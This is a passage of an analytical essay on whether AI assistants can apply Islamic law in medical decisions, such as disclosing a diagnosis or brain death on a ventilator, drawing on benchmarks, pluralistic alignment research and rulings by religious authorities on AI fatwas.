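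Surveys support Alfahmi's view of what patients want. Alzahrani and colleagues surveyed 304 cancer patients and 277 relatives at King Abdullah Medical City in Makkah. They found that 83.6% of the patients wanted to know the details of their diagnosis or the stage of their cancer, while only 59.9% of the relatives agreed that patients needed to know. The relatives feared that a bad emotional reaction would hinder recovery. In an earlier Saudi study that Alfahmi cites, most patients wanted their families to share in decisions but did not want doctors to hide important information at the family's request.

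These figures are about diagnosis and stage, and a patient may want to know her stage without wanting to hear that she has days left. The survey may also have missed patients whose families had kept the word "cancer" from them. Alfahmi reports a Turkish study that supports the families' fear of psychiatric harm, but also a systematic review that found more anxiety among uninformed patients. The families' case depends on the belief that disclosure does harm. For a jurist, a survey can't establish what Islam requires, but it can correct that belief if it is mistaken.

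The Islamic answer here agrees with the four principles and opposes local custom. Developers who try to respect a region's values can easily confuse its religion with its customs. *Saudi-Alignment Benchmark* (2025), for example, tests models on Saudi cultural norms as well as knowledge of the country. A model trained to fit such norms might learn to defer to the family, and its developer might believe this made it more Islamic.

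The agreement with the four principles is less striking than it looks, because Alfahmi equates the maxim on harm with non-maleficence, cites Beauchamp and Childress on lying, and sets out to defend competent patients against their families. The two approaches could still lead to different conclusions about a patient who says she would rather not know. Respect for autonomy would normally let her decline the information. Alfahmi appeals to patients' preferences throughout, but the arguments from debt and repentance apply to this patient too, and Alfahmi calls disclosure mandatory without an exception for her.

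### Attempts to build it into AI

Researchers have been considering Islamic language models for some years. *Building Domain-Specific LLMs Faithful To The Islamic Worldview* (2023) examined the difficulties of building one and proposed ways to evaluate how faithful it is to Islamic principles. More recent work includes a design for intensive care, a working question-answering system and a test.

Hehsan, who works in an anaesthesiology and critical care department in Malaysia, created the design, which maps each aim of Islamic law to a decision that software might make about sedating a patient. To protect religion, the software proposes breaks in sedation at prayer times if the patient is stable. To protect intellect, it flags sedation that has lasted more than 72 hours and prompts the team to discuss a lighter dose. To protect lineage, it avoids drugs that could injure a pregnant patient's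 fetus. In one of his scenarios, the software recommends a long infusion of midazolam, a sedative, for an elderly patient with a poor prognosis. Opioid-based comfort sedation would fit the aims of the law better, so that the patient stays clear-headed enough for final acts of worship.

Much of this is already good intensive care, and a secular team would also want to avoid deep sedation and harm to a fetus. The scheme adds the breaks for prayer and the final worship. An AI model working from the four principles might suggest these if the patient had mentioned prayer, but a heavily sedated patient can't raise the subject. Hehsan offers the scheme as a conceptual model and reports no trial of it.

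A working system exists in Qatar, though not for medicine. *Fanar-Sadiq* (Abbas, Ouzzani and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that sorts each question into one of nine types and sends it to a suitable module. Questions about rulings go to a module that retrieves documents, states the scope and assumptions of a ruling, separates the ruling from its evidence and cites both. Inheritance questions go to a calculator with fixed rules. Where the Hanafi school and the majority divide an estate differently, the calculator returns both results. In under a year, people have used the system about 1.9 million times and liked 77.4% of the 6,441 answers they rated.

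Inheritance law suits a calculator because jurists worked out most of the reasoning long ago and expressed the results as fractions. Even so, Abbas and colleagues warn that the calculator may cover only some schools and some disputed cases, and that the system doesn't replace qualified scholars. The Qatari assistant mainly automates the second of the six steps, the search for a text or a settled ruling. A medical assistant would also need the later steps, which depend far more on judgement.

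*IslamTrust* tests how well a model's answers match ethical principles on which the Sunni schools agree. It has 406 multiple-choice questions in Arabic and English across six domains, including misconceptions, ethics and everyday decisions, according to ELTE's *IslamTrust Project Presented at MusIML Workshop Co-located With NeurIPS 2025* (2025), an announcement from the university where most of the test's developers work. The developers tested Arabic-focused models, and the best one matched the expected answers only 66.5% of the time (71.43% in Arabic and 61.58% in English). They attributed the low scores to a shortage of Islamic ethical writing in the training data and a tendency to fall back on general or non-Islamic knowledge when a question was ambiguous.

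That finding is now out of date. When Abbas and colleagues ran the same test in 2026, GPT-5 scored 95.2% and Gemini-3-Pro 95.6%, or about 18 wrong answers out of 406. The Arabic-focused models still scored lower, with Fanar-2-27B at 83.2% and ALLaM-7B at 57.4%. A general-purpose model apparently doesn't need special Islamic training to recognise what the Sunni schools agree on.

Recognising an answer in a list is much easier than producing one, though. On open-ended questions written like requests for a fatwa, the best model in the same comparison scored only 67%. *Saudi-Alignment Benchmark* reports a similar pattern and warns that testing only recognition may overestimate how well a model fits a culture.

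In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Islamic Ethics*, Elmahjub (2023) regards the prevailing debate on AI ethics as largely Western and proposes a pluralist approach to ethical benchmarking, in which Islamic standards for judging AI would count alongside others. The central standard is maslaha, usually translated as public interest or benefit, which he defines as an ethical state of affairs in harmony with God's will. He finds two interpretations of maslaha in the tradition, one based on welfare and the other on duty, and accepts that they coexist.

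### Opposite conclusions and missing schools

Elmahjub's two interpretations create a difficulty for the six steps. He points out that Islamic jurisprudence can support building AI infrastructure to maximise utility, and can equally support refusing to treat utility as the only measure of value. The same split could arise over whether to tell the dying woman. On the welfare reading, the answer might depend on how she would spend her last days, and a psychiatrist's opinion could settle it, whereas on the duty reading her debts would matter even if the news made her miserable.

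Scholars also disagree about how to interpret maslaha. In *Navigating the Intersections of AI and Islamic Ethics*, Elmahjub replies to a commentary by Dr. Raquib that challenged his interpretation of maslaha, his account of standard Islamic values and his use of jurisprudence to assess AI. A developer who wrote only "apply maslaha" in a system prompt would leave the choice of interpretation to the model.

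Alfahmi's article contains an even plainer example. Saudi clinicians often invoke the maxim on harm to justify hiding a diagnosis, but Alfahmi invokes it to forbid doing so. A relative who wanted the diagnosis hidden could also appeal to the centrality of family and community in Islamic ethics, which Muhsin and colleagues contrast with Western individualism. Their abstract does not mention disclosure, but this emphasis could easily favour the family's authority.

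A language model may make this worse. *From RAG to Agentic RAG for Faithful Islamic Question Answering* (2026) notes that evaluations have found models' moral behaviour highly sensitive to framing. The son might ask how to protect his mother from harm, while a nurse might ask whether she may deceive a patient. They could receive well-organised arguments from the maxims that reach opposite conclusions.

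A defender can reply that the four principles are no more determinate, and that Islamic law at least offers some rules of priority. Alfahmi ranks permanent interests above temporary ones and religion above wealth, which rules out some arguments. The son would have to show that his mother's peace of mind outweighed her last chance to repent, which is hard to do from Islamic premises. The reply seems right for this case because few Muslims doubt that debts and repentance matter, so the dispute is mostly about how much they matter and about the facts.

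Such agreement is rarer in the cases hospitals find difficult. IslamTrust can score an answer as correct because its developers kept to principles that the Sunni schools share, but a question such as whether brain death is death has no agreed answer to score. *From RAG to Agentic RAG* acknowledges that many Islamic questions have several valid answers across the schools, yet its test, like IslamTrust's, uses questions with a single correct answer. A model could therefore get full marks on either test and still be unable to help the daughter.

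*Dataset Card for IslamTrust* (Lahmar, Arafat and colleagues, 2025) lists the websites IslamQA.info and IslamQA.org as the main sources of the answers, along with Islamic websites in general. This raises a further doubt, because a website's answer to a questioner may report a consensus accurately but isn't itself a consensus.

A Sunni consensus also leaves out the Shia. *IslamicMMLU* (2026), a test of models' Islamic knowledge, reports the same limit, and the Qatari inheritance calculator is also Sunni. This may hardly matter for the dying woman, since Shia Muslims also care about debts and repentance. It matters more for the procedure itself, because Ja'fari jurists don't use the analogy in the third step, and even a sound argument from a model can't replace the ruling of a marja'. A developer would need at least two versions of the procedure and a way to find out which one the patient wants.

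### Padela's criticisms of the method

In *Methodological and Discursive Considerations for Developing the Field of Islamic Bioethics*, Padela, a physician who wants the field to succeed, first objects to "fatwa-hunting", the practice of collecting fatwas and treating them as the Islamic position. Fatwas are non-binding, so a collection of them does not establish a norm, and the published ones may not be representative. An assistant that searched a fatwa database and reported the most common answer would make the same mistake.

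Teaching the assistant the method instead of the rulings avoids part of this objection. But Padela thinks the aims of the law also give clinicians too little guidance, for example at the end of life. Fatwas generally allow doctors to withdraw life support when treatment is futile, but they also forbid euthanasia and tell doctors to use every available means. Writers then cite the preservation of life as a reason to continue treatment where practical. Neither the fatwas nor this aim explains what preserving life involves, what counts as life, or how much weight to give reduced consciousness or the cost of care.

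His remedy is an Islamic theory of medicine that would define the ends of medicine, futile care and the sort of life worth preserving. He suggests God's attribute as the Healer as one starting point. Jurists could then apply the law with a clearer idea of what doctors are for. A model could draft such a theory quickly, but the draft would have no authority until scholars accepted it.

Padela also finds the jurists' picture of medicine out of date. Fatwas often treat illness as an acute event that a doctor cures, whereas most clinical work is now managing chronic disease. Writers permit medicines with pork ingredients on the ground of necessity, because the drugs save lives. But hundreds of people have to take some preventive heart drugs for a long time to prevent one death. It is unclear whether a benefit of that size amounts to necessity for any one of them.

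An assistant can help by supplying the current figures at the first step. Jurists can also fit probabilities into the ranking of certainty, conjecture and doubt, but they would still have to agree how large a benefit must be before it lifts a prohibition.

Padela also thinks social science is largely missing from jurists' reasoning. Studies show that most relatives who make decisions for a dying patient find it highly stressful. The maxim that harm must be eliminated seems to cover that stress, but jurists consider such findings late, if at all. Alfahmi's use of the Makkah survey partly addresses this gap, because it brings evidence about patients and relatives into an argument based on the aims of the law.

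Local law also matters. Illinois puts a patient's spouse ahead of his adult children as the person who decides for him, while Islamic law has its own order of guardianship. Padela adds that, according to Islamic legal writing, Muslims in a Muslim land have a religious obligation to obey state law, so the right answer for the same family could change with the country. An assistant can look up the statute if it is instructed to ask where the patient is.

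Padela concedes that some of these gaps may reflect different priorities. Many authors write in Muslim societies, where people may worry less about the relationship between doctor and patient than the founders of modern bioethics did. He still wants social scientists, epidemiologists, philosophers and theologians to join the jurists and physicians in the discussion.

*AI, Brain Death Detection, and Islamic Law* (2026) supports his complaint about outdated medicine. It finds that most Islamic bioethics papers on brain death cite clinical criteria that newer ones have replaced. It proposes that Islamic scholarly bodies set up standing technical committees with access to neurologists and machine-learning researchers, and suggests that jurists may need a doctrine of when a machine's probabilistic output counts as evidence. Such committees could improve the facts used in the first step. But the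 daughter's question also depends on what counts as life, and an assistant that worked through all six steps for her would have to assume an answer to that before applying the maxim on certainty to her father.

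## The case for presenting several rulings and following the patient's own school

The assistant could report the answers that qualified jurists have already given about cases like the father on the ventilator, instead of deriving its own. The daughter would learn which jurists count brain death as death, which wait for the heart to stop, and roughly why. If she said which school or scholar her family follows, the assistant would tell her what that authority has ruled. The developer would not have to settle what counts as life, because the Islamic tradition accepts many differences between qualified jurists as legitimate. Jurists call this recognised disagreement, or ikhtilaf.

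Ahmad (2026) writes in *Islamic Chatbots in the Age of Large Language Models* that existing chatbots for Muslims generally give a single fluent answer, which tends to make a legitimate disagreement look like a consensus. Users can't tell an established but contested ruling from one the model made up, because both are written in the same confident prose. Ahmad recommends that chatbots show several authoritative opinions where they exist and label the school behind each.

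### Three kinds of pluralism

AI researchers call the general aim pluralistic alignment. The survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) describes three versions, which would lead to quite different answers about brain death.

Overton pluralism means showing the range of views that people hold or regard as defensible. The assistant would answer the question about the father by setting out each position that qualified jurists take. Wu and Bodhwani suggest judging such an answer by two fractions. Coverage is the share of the real positions that the model mentions, and validity is the share of the positions it mentions that are real. If jurists hold three positions on brain death and the assistant lists four, only two of which any jurist holds, its coverage is 2/3 and its validity is 2/4. A model can raise its coverage by listing more positions, so a developer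 has to check both fractions.

Under steerable pluralism, the model follows a perspective that the user or developer has stated. If the daughter says that her family is Hanafi, the assistant reports what Hanafi authorities have ruled. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a model can change its answer when a group is named without getting any closer to what the group thinks. They therefore measure how far the model is from the group's actual views before and after steering. For a school of law, the model's answers have to be compared with the school's rulings, because a survey of its followers would measure their own opinions.

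Distributional pluralism means matching how common each view is in a population:

P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

Here x is the question, y is a possible answer and g is the group whose views count. P_M is the probability that the model gives answer y, and P_H is the share of people in the group who give it. If 60% of the relevant scholars accept brain death as death and 40% don't, a model that samples its answer in that ratio will say the father has died to 60% of the people who ask. Two relatives who ask separately have a 48% chance (2 × 0.6 × 0.4) of getting conflicting answers. If three relatives ask, the chance of conflicting answers rises to 72%.

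The assistant could avoid these conflicts by stating in every answer what percentage of scholars hold each view. But that would require counting the scholars, and it is unclear whether a council of forty jurists counts as one opinion or forty, or whether a fatwa copied by ten websites counts once or ten times.

Even an accurate count would not have religious authority. If the family is Shia and their marja' is among the 40%, they follow his ruling, however many scholars disagree with him. Wu and Bodhwani make the general point that even accurately knowing people's opinions does not settle what a system ought to do with them.

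Majority opinion has some weight in the tradition. In *Difference of Opinion*, a guide for lay Sunni Muslims, Khan (2019) quotes a saying attributed to the Prophet that believers who see disagreement should follow the great majority. He also lists the majority view among the rules of thumb a layperson can use. But a person using that rule would follow the majority every time, whereas a sampling model would give 40% of families the minority's ruling by chance.

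An accurate average can also hide serious errors. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, 80% of one group and 20% of a second group of equal size prefer option A. A model that swaps the two groups' preferences still matches the overall split of 50 to 50. If the groups were two schools of law, the model would be accurate on average while mostly giving each school's followers the other school's ruling.

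Distributional pluralism is therefore a poor aim for a medical assistant. The case for presenting several rulings and following the patient's own school rests on steerable pluralism for users who name a school or scholar and Overton pluralism for those who don't.

### Disagreement in Islamic legal theory

Classical jurists argued over whether every mujtahid, a jurist qualified to derive rulings, is correct. According to *The Classical Juristic Debate on Whether Every Mujtahid was Correct* (2023), the question was whether a right answer exists where the revealed sources leave room for disagreement. A minority held that none does, so two qualified jurists who reach opposite conclusions about the ventilator can both be correct, as long as the evidence supports each conclusion. The majority held that God knows one right answer and that all the others are wrong. But since people cannot be certain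 which answer is right, they must respect every position that a qualified scholar has reached by doing his utmost.

Both theories allow an assistant to present several rulings, though they affect its wording. If it told the daughter that both rulings were correct, it would side with the minority of classical jurists. It can avoid this by saying that qualified jurists hold each ruling. Khan similarly distinguishes a valid opinion, which rests on a serious scholarly effort to interpret the sources, from a correct one. He compares jurists to doctors, who may disagree about the best chemotherapy for a cancer but agree that antibiotics won't treat it.

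The assistant also needs a test for which opinions to include, and Khan gives five conditions. The opinion must come from a qualified scholar, agree with any established consensus, and stay within the range of views that early Muslims and authoritative scholars expressed, unless the question is new. It must not rest on a source or ideology foreign to Islam, and it must not contradict clear and definitive texts.

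Some scholars add that an opinion must not contradict what people can observe. Khan's example is the maximum length of a pregnancy, which Hanafi jurists once put at two years and jurists of the other three Sunni schools at four or more. He also recounts a report about a badly wounded man who asked his companions whether he still had to take a ritual bath. They told him he did, and he died from it. When the Prophet heard, he said that they had killed him, and asked why they had not sought advice when they did not know. An assistant would therefore have Islamic grounds for leaving out a ruling that would kill the patient or that rests on a refuted medical claim. But someone would have to decide which medical claims count as refuted, and the dispute over brain death is partly about how relevant the medical facts are.

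The Maliki school takes opposing views into account, a practice called mura'at al-khilaf. *The Special Characteristics of the Mālikī Madhhab* (al-Ta'wīl, 2004), a lecture before the king of Morocco, lists this practice among the school's legal sources and gives examples of the school's openness to others. A Maliki may pray behind an imam of another school who leaves out something Malikis consider essential, if the imam's own school does not require it. Malikis may depart from their school's view in times of need. When no Maliki scholar has addressed a new question, some Malikis adopt the Shafi'i or Hanafi answer, though others object.

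Malik, the founder of the Maliki school, believed that only one view could be correct, yet he refused when the caliph proposed imposing his school on all Muslims. Al-Ta'wīl, who tells this story, was praising his own school and had reason to emphasize its tolerance. But Khan tells it too, and quotes Malik as replying that scholars' differences are a mercy from God.

El Kouani (2025), in *The Principle of Considering Juristic Disagreement in the Mālikī School*, recommends the practice to fatwa councils that serve Muslims in the West, where conflicting fatwas cause confusion and weaken communities. El Kouani wants councils to issue inclusive fatwas that allow for differences within a community, so a council would still consider the opposing view and then reach a ruling. This supports the assistant only in part, because an assistant that lists the rulings leaves that last step to the daughter.

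A well-known maxim forbids Muslims to condemn one another over disputed matters. *Between the Errors of Scholars & Bigoted Followers* (The Humble I, 2018) explains that a person may not censure an act if its wrongness is known only through a jurist's interpretation. The jurist al-Qaradawi argues that no mujtahid may negate another on such a question, because each is equally liable to be right or wrong. *The Etiquette of Disagreement and the Chaos of Reality* (Al-Khalayleh, 2025) traces this etiquette to the Prophet's conduct. He told a group of Companions to pray the afternoon prayer only when they reached the tribe of Banu Qurayza. When time ran short, some prayed on the road and others waited, and he rebuked neither group.

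An assistant would break this rule if it told one family that stopping the ventilator was murder, or another that continuing it was un-Islamic. But the rule doesn't require the assistant to treat all rulings as equally strong. The fatwa website IslamQA quotes the medieval jurist Ibn Taymiyya as rejecting the use of force in disputed matters, but adds that scholars have always debated which view the evidence favours. Khan notes that scholars also grade opinions within a school as "relied upon", "preferred" or "popularly held". An assistant could pass on these grades if it made clear who had assigned them.

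### Evidence from health questions

Research on pluralism in health has mostly measured whether models mention enough values, which is easier than reporting rulings. Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues (2025) built *VITAL*, a test of 13,601 short situations and 5,245 multiple-choice questions taken from existing surveys, polls and collections of moral dilemmas. They used a language model to pick out the items about health. People who checked a tenth of the dataset judged 80% of that sample to be related to health.

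The Overton part of VITAL has 1,649 situations, each with a list of values at stake. For "Abstain from vaccination", the values are health, autonomy and the duty to protect others. The model being tested writes a free response, and another model estimates what share of the listed values the response covers.

Shetty and colleagues compared several ways of including a wider range of values in the answer. The simplest was to ask for pluralism in the prompt. The most elaborate was ModPlural, in which several smaller models, each trained on material from a different community, comment on the situation and a main model summarises their comments. Prompting covered more values than ModPlural in all eight models with alignment training, but ModPlural did better in two of the eight versions without it.

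ModPlural's poor results may partly reflect the scoring method, which favours longer answers. With ChatGPT as the main model, ModPlural's answers averaged about five sentences, while those from prompting averaged nearly twelve. But prompting also did best against ModPlural when people compared pairs of answers. ModPlural was more competitive at matching the distribution of people's opinions, the least important aim here.

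Zhong, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare*, replaced the fixed community models with roles that a model generates for each situation. One example is a "Public Health Steward", a utilitarian with a duty to reduce harm to the population. The main model summarises comments written from six such roles. The method requires no additional training.

In *VISPA*, Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) describe a system that picks the six most relevant values from a pool of 31 and writes a separate comment for each. As it writes each comment, it shifts the model's internal activations in a direction that researchers have associated with that value. A main model then combines the comments. The system writes them separately because pushing one answer towards several conflicting values at once tends to dilute all of them.

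The three papers share two authors and report the same scores for the unmodified models, so their results are comparable. The table gives the percentage of values that each method covered in models with alignment training.

| Main model | Unmodified | Prompting | ModPlural | Role-driven | VISPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 20.8 | 22.9 | 15.4 | 23.1 | 35.9 |
| Gemma-7B | 38.6 | 40.6 | 22.2 | 30.2 | 43.8 |
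| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.4 | 34.4 | 22.3 | 44.3 | 36.5 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 18.9 | 27.4 | 24.5 | 25.4 | 30.7 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 19.4 | 33.0 | 14.8 | 22.3 | 35.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 31.3 | 29.4 | 25.1 | 42.7 | 37.9 |
| ChatGPT | 26.7 | 32.2 | 18.1 | 21.1 | 34.9 |

The role-driven method beat ModPlural on all seven models, but Gemma-7B and ChatGPT did better unmodified. VISPA had the highest coverage on five of the seven. Neither of the later papers includes prompting in its main comparison, and adding it makes their gains look smaller. The role-driven method beat prompting on only three models, while VISPA beat prompting on all seven, but by less than 3.5 points on five of them. A hospital could reasonably start with a well-written prompt, especially as the models tested are several generations behind those of late 2026.

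Even full coverage on VITAL would leave the daughter without the information she asked for. One of its situations is about donating a kidney when the donor has only one. The prompted answer mentioned that cultural and religious beliefs might make donation taboo and that people should respect them, but it did not name a religion or give its scholars' views. VISPA's pool of values includes spirituality, honour and Confucianism but no school of Islamic law. A model steered towards spirituality might write a sympathetic paragraph about prayer without giving any jurist's view of the ventilator.

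The steerable part of VITAL is closer to what a Hanafi patient needs, because it tests whether a model keeps to a stated value or to the views of a stated group. Six of the seven models did so between 58% and 67% of the time with the role-driven method. The steerable items averaged only 2.3 options each, so this is not very far above guessing. A patient who names her school and gets another school's ruling a third of the time would be worse off than one who gets no ruling, since she would believe she was following her own school.

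Retrieval seems a better method than steering for rulings. The Qatari inheritance calculator returns both results where the Hanafis and the majority differ, but it covers one narrow subject, and a medical assistant would have to do the same for many. Someone would still have to test whether the assistant's list of rulings was complete and genuine, and there is hardly any research on this. Wu and Bodhwani surveyed 70 works that were public by October 14, 2026. Of these, 29 stated both a kind of pluralism and the people whose views it should reflect. Only four of the 29 dealt with Overton pluralism, and all four took their range of views from a population as a whole. None of the four tested whether a model could show the range of views within a particular country or subgroup.

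A hospital in Lahore or Beirut would need such a test, for instance to check whether an assistant can identify where Hanafi jurists disagree with one another. Wu and Bodhwani acknowledge that the gap may partly reflect the survey's strict criteria. They propose asking several well-sampled groups the same contested question and recording which views each group considers defensible. For religious rulings, the groups would have to consist of muftis from each school, and the record would have to show who holds each view and who considers it unacceptable. The record would also help separate real disagreement from a model's uncertainty, since a model may give three different answers either because jurists hold three positions or because it hasn't reliably learned the one position they share.

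### Choosing the easiest ruling

If an assistant sets out the schools' rulings side by side, a patient can pick the easiest one every time. IslamQA's *Is it permissible for a Muslim to choose the easiest scholarly opinion?* (2000) firmly says this is not permissible. It argues that scholars disagree about most matters beyond the basic principles of Islam, so a person who always took the lightest view would escape most of the law's obligations. It also repeats an old saying that whoever follows concessions has become a heretic.

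A patient can also combine rulings from different schools, which jurists call talfiq, and end up with a practice that no school accepts. Suppose a female nurse draws blood from a man who has already washed for prayer. Hanafi jurists hold that flowing blood breaks his state of purity but that her touch does not. Shafi'i jurists generally hold the reverse. If he takes the Shafi'i view on blood and the Hanafi view on touch, he will pray without washing again, although both schools would require him to wash. An assistant that answered his questions about blood and touch separately, giving the lighter ruling each time, could lead him to this result unnoticed.

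Mohd Hafiz et al. (2023), in *Pemikiran Ulama Muta'akhkhirin Berhubung Pengamalan Konsep Talfiq*, found three objections to talfiq in the works of later jurists: it can lead to an opinion that most scholars reject, it encourages people to hunt for concessions, and it harms religion. Zarabozo (2018), in *Principles of "Fatwaa Making"*, a paper for an American assembly of jurists, counts concessions and talfiq among the contested options that muftis have traditionally used. SeekersGuidance's *Clarifying the Issue of Talfiq in Islamic Law* notes that the considerations differ for laypeople and muftis.

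The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Exemption and its Ruling* (1993) takes a middle position. The academy, a body of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, forbids people to take another school's easier ruling merely because they want to. It allows them to take one under six conditions:

- scholars recognise the ruling as legitimate and have not described it as aberrant;
- the person needs it to relieve hardship, which may be private;
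- the person is capable of making the choice, or relies on someone with a recognised ability to make it;
- the result is not a forbidden combination of schools;
- the person does not use it as a pretext for something unlawful;
- the person feels at ease in taking it.

The academy forbids a combination if, for example, it goes against a consensus or produces a situation that no mujtahid has approved, as happens to the man who gives blood.

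Many patients would meet the hardship condition. A man who has blood drawn several times a day has a better claim to the Shafi'i rule on bleeding than a healthy man who dislikes washing. Some early scholars also valued leniency. Khan quotes the eighth-century jurist Sufyan al-Thawri as saying that a trustworthy scholar shows real understanding of the law by granting a legitimate concession, since anyone can be strict. But Sufyan was praising scholars who grant concessions, so his remark doesn't justify patients seeking them out.

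An assistant can help a patient meet some of the academy's conditions. It can leave out rulings that scholars have called aberrant and warn him when the answers he has received come from different schools. It can't know his motives, but it can ask what makes his own school's ruling hard for him. A developer might object that policing motives isn't the assistant's job, since any patient can compare fatwa websites. That objection seems fair for an assistant that only informs people, but less convincing for one that a hospital presents as following Islamic ethics, because the academy's rules would then apply to the help it gives.

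Following the patient's own school by default reduces the problem. The assistant would give one ruling first and mention others only if the patient asked or described a hardship. She could still change the school in her settings before each question, but she would have to do so deliberately. Ahmad worries that personalisation could enclose users in an echo chamber where they never encounter other Muslims' views. The assistant could address this by noting briefly that other schools differ.

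The default works only if the assistant knows whom to follow. Many Muslims have no settled school, and guessing one from a name or nationality risks the stereotyping that Wu and Bodhwani warn against. In the ventilator case, the patient is unconscious, and his daughter may follow a different scholar than he does. The schools also took shape centuries before ventilators, so "the Hanafi ruling" on brain death may be several rulings by modern Hanafi jurists and councils.

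For someone in the daughter's position, Khan suggests asking a trusted teacher, following the majority of jurists, or taking the safer view. These can conflict, since the majority might accept brain death while the safer view would be to wait for the heart to stop. Khan also thinks a scholar should know the range of opinions to select the most suitable one, and should not confuse people by presenting them all. The daughter has no obvious reason to prefer the easier ruling, and may not know which one that is. Her difficulty is choosing between jurists whose arguments she can't assess. The academy's third condition would let her rely on someone with a recognised ability to choose, but the assistant has no such recognition.

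## The case for referring religious questions to human scholars

The daughter can take her question to someone whom Muslims do recognise as qualified to choose between jurists. The assistant would explain what brain death is, which tests the doctors have done and what would happen if they stopped the ventilator, then help her reach a scholar for the religious question. Since 2025, religious authorities in several countries have asked for roughly this division of work.

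### What religious authorities have said about AI

Egypt's state fatwa body, Dar al-Ifta, ruled in *Using AI applications to obtain fatwas* that nobody may rely on such applications to obtain a fatwa. It was replying to a Muslim who often asked them for rulings. The Arabic original, *حكم استخدام تطبيقات الذكاء الاصطناعي (AI) في الاستفتاء*, is dated September 22, 2025 and lists Nazir Ayyad, Egypt's Grand Mufti, as the author.

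Ayyad writes that using AI is permissible in principle and that its legal grade depends on its purpose, but he objects to its use for fatwas. He argues that AI applications have no sound method and can't assess the facts they start from, so their answers may be right, wrong or contrary to established rulings. Rulings based on custom must also change when the custom does, and Ayyad quotes the medieval jurist al-Qarafi, who considered it ignorance of the religion to keep applying the old ruling. A mufti must also be a legally accountable Muslim who is honest, of sound mind and able to derive rulings, and people may not rely on anyone who lacks these qualities, however learned.

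Better models could meet some of these objections but not others. Ayyad writes that no current application matches human flexibility, which leaves room for a future one to do so. But a model that made no mistakes would still not be a legally accountable Muslim. A developer who reports a high score on a test of Islamic law has therefore answered only the objection about errors.

Vetogate's *عالم أزهري يحذر من خطورة استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي في الإفتاء* (2026) reports objections that Mustafa Abdel Karim, who sits on the Grand Mufti's advisory committee, raised on Egyptian television in July 2026. He warned that chatbots draw on material that specialists have not fully reviewed and attribute opinions to scholars who never held them. He added that even a chatbot that reports jurists' opinions correctly isn't fit to choose between them, because a fatwa depends on the questioner's situation. He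 accepts AI as an aid for researchers but not as a mufti for the public.

Indonesian officials took a similar view that summer. According to Republika's *Kemenag* (2026), the religious affairs ministry accepted that young people like the "AI ustaz" (AI religious teacher) but denied that it could replace scholars. *Ustadz AI tidak Bisa Menjadi Rujukan Agama* (Layli, 2026), a blog post, reports ministry director Muchlis Hanafi's argument that Islamic learning includes context, method and wisdom as well as texts, so people should take questions that need a ruling to scholars and religious institutions.

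Three weeks later, Indonesia's council of religious scholars (MUI) declared a "digital jihad" against learning religion from AI without a teacher, as *MUI Canangkan Jihad Digital* (2026) reports. The council stressed *sanad*, the chain of teachers through which a scholar receives his knowledge. A model may have been trained on the same books a scholar has studied, but no teacher has examined it and authorised it to teach. In November, fatwa boards from several countries met in Istanbul and declared that nobody should regard AI applications as a fatwa authority, according to Haberler's *Diyanet'in fetva toplantısı sonuç bildirgesinde yapay zeka uyarısı yer aldı* (2026).

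The International Islamic Fiqh Academy, whose conditions for taking an easier ruling the previous section described, has said much less. Its *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which its council passed in Doha in May 2025, makes developing and using AI permissible by default under six conditions:

- its purpose, use, funding and outcomes are lawful;
- it brings benefit and prevents harm;
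- it does not insult beliefs, religions or religious symbols;
- it protects information and preserves rights and freedoms;
- it does not threaten individual, social or national security;
- its use is honest, properly documented and transparent.

The resolution does not mention fatwas or medicine. The academy recommended only specialised symposiums and a study of whether AI should have legal personality. A developer therefore can't cite the resolution for or against an assistant that answers religious questions. However, its last condition is a reason for any such assistant to show where its rulings come from.

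Most of these bodies issue fatwas themselves, and chatbots compete with them. In *Does AI rebuild authority or dissolve it?*, an essay on Turkey, Koru (2026) remarks that the clergy will naturally argue that AI can't do their job, "but they would, wouldn't they?" Their reasons may still be right, but their interest in the outcome is a good reason to look closely at what a mufti does that software can't.

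### What a mufti adds to a text

Jordan's fatwa department describes a fatwa as having four pillars: the mufti, the questioner, the incident and the ruling. Its article *Artificial Intelligence An Assistant or a Mufti* points out that the first three can be present without a ruling, because the matter needs more research or the mufti has a good reason not to answer. The department doubts that any machine could judge when to withhold a ruling. Al-Sharif (2026), in *Utilizing Artificial Intelligence in Issuing Fatwas*, also published by the department, adds that the mufti must consider the people involved and the likely consequences.

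In the ventilator case, a careful mufti would probably want to know which tests the doctors had done and whether the father had ever said what he wanted. He might also find out that the daughter's brother has accused her of wanting to kill their father. In *Resolving Family Issues*, Ayyad writes that a question about marriage which seems to need a simple ruling may instead need reconciliation, counselling or mediation. The same could be true here, so the mufti might speak to the brother before ruling.

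An assistant can ask questions too, and with access to the father's records it might know more about his brain than the mufti does. Ayyad writes only that AI does not "necessarily" understand the questioner's circumstances fully. A mufti who answers strangers online or on air also knows very little about the person asking. The difference in knowledge is one of degree, though a mufti can telephone the brother, while the assistant can talk only to whoever is typing.

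The argument from responsibility is harder to answer. Ayyad's fatwa quotes al-Nawawi, a thirteenth-century jurist, who called the mufti an heir of the prophets and reported a saying that the mufti signs on God's behalf. A mufti who expects to answer to God for a mistake has a strong motive to admit ignorance. His responsibility also matters to the person who asks. Ayyad cites the verse "ask the people of knowledge if you do not know". If the daughter asks a qualified scholar and follows his answer, she has done what the verse requires, even if he is mistaken. She could get the same answer word for word from an assistant without fulfilling this duty. A court might hold the developer liable for bad advice, but that would not reassure her that she had done her duty.

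*Artificial Intelligence in the Realm of Fatwa* (Meerangani, Rosele and colleagues, 2026) compares ChatGPT's answers with fatwas that Malaysian institutions issued between 2018 and 2024. ChatGPT could connect new topics to the legal maxims and aims of Islamic law. But it mixed sources without ranking them, and on cryptocurrency it summarised global opinion while leaving out Malaysia's own fatwa councils. Meerangani and colleagues call the result "informational fiqh", knowledge about the law that lacks the authority of a ruling.

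Their comparison is qualitative and gives no error rates, and one of the four researchers works for a mufti's office whose fatwas were part of the standard. A developer could also fix the omission of local councils by adding their fatwas to the documents the model retrieves, though the point about authority would remain. *Fatwā and AI*, a literature review, likewise recommends a partnership in which AI makes muftis more efficient but muftis still judge which kind of ruling suits each situation.

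### Which authority to defer to

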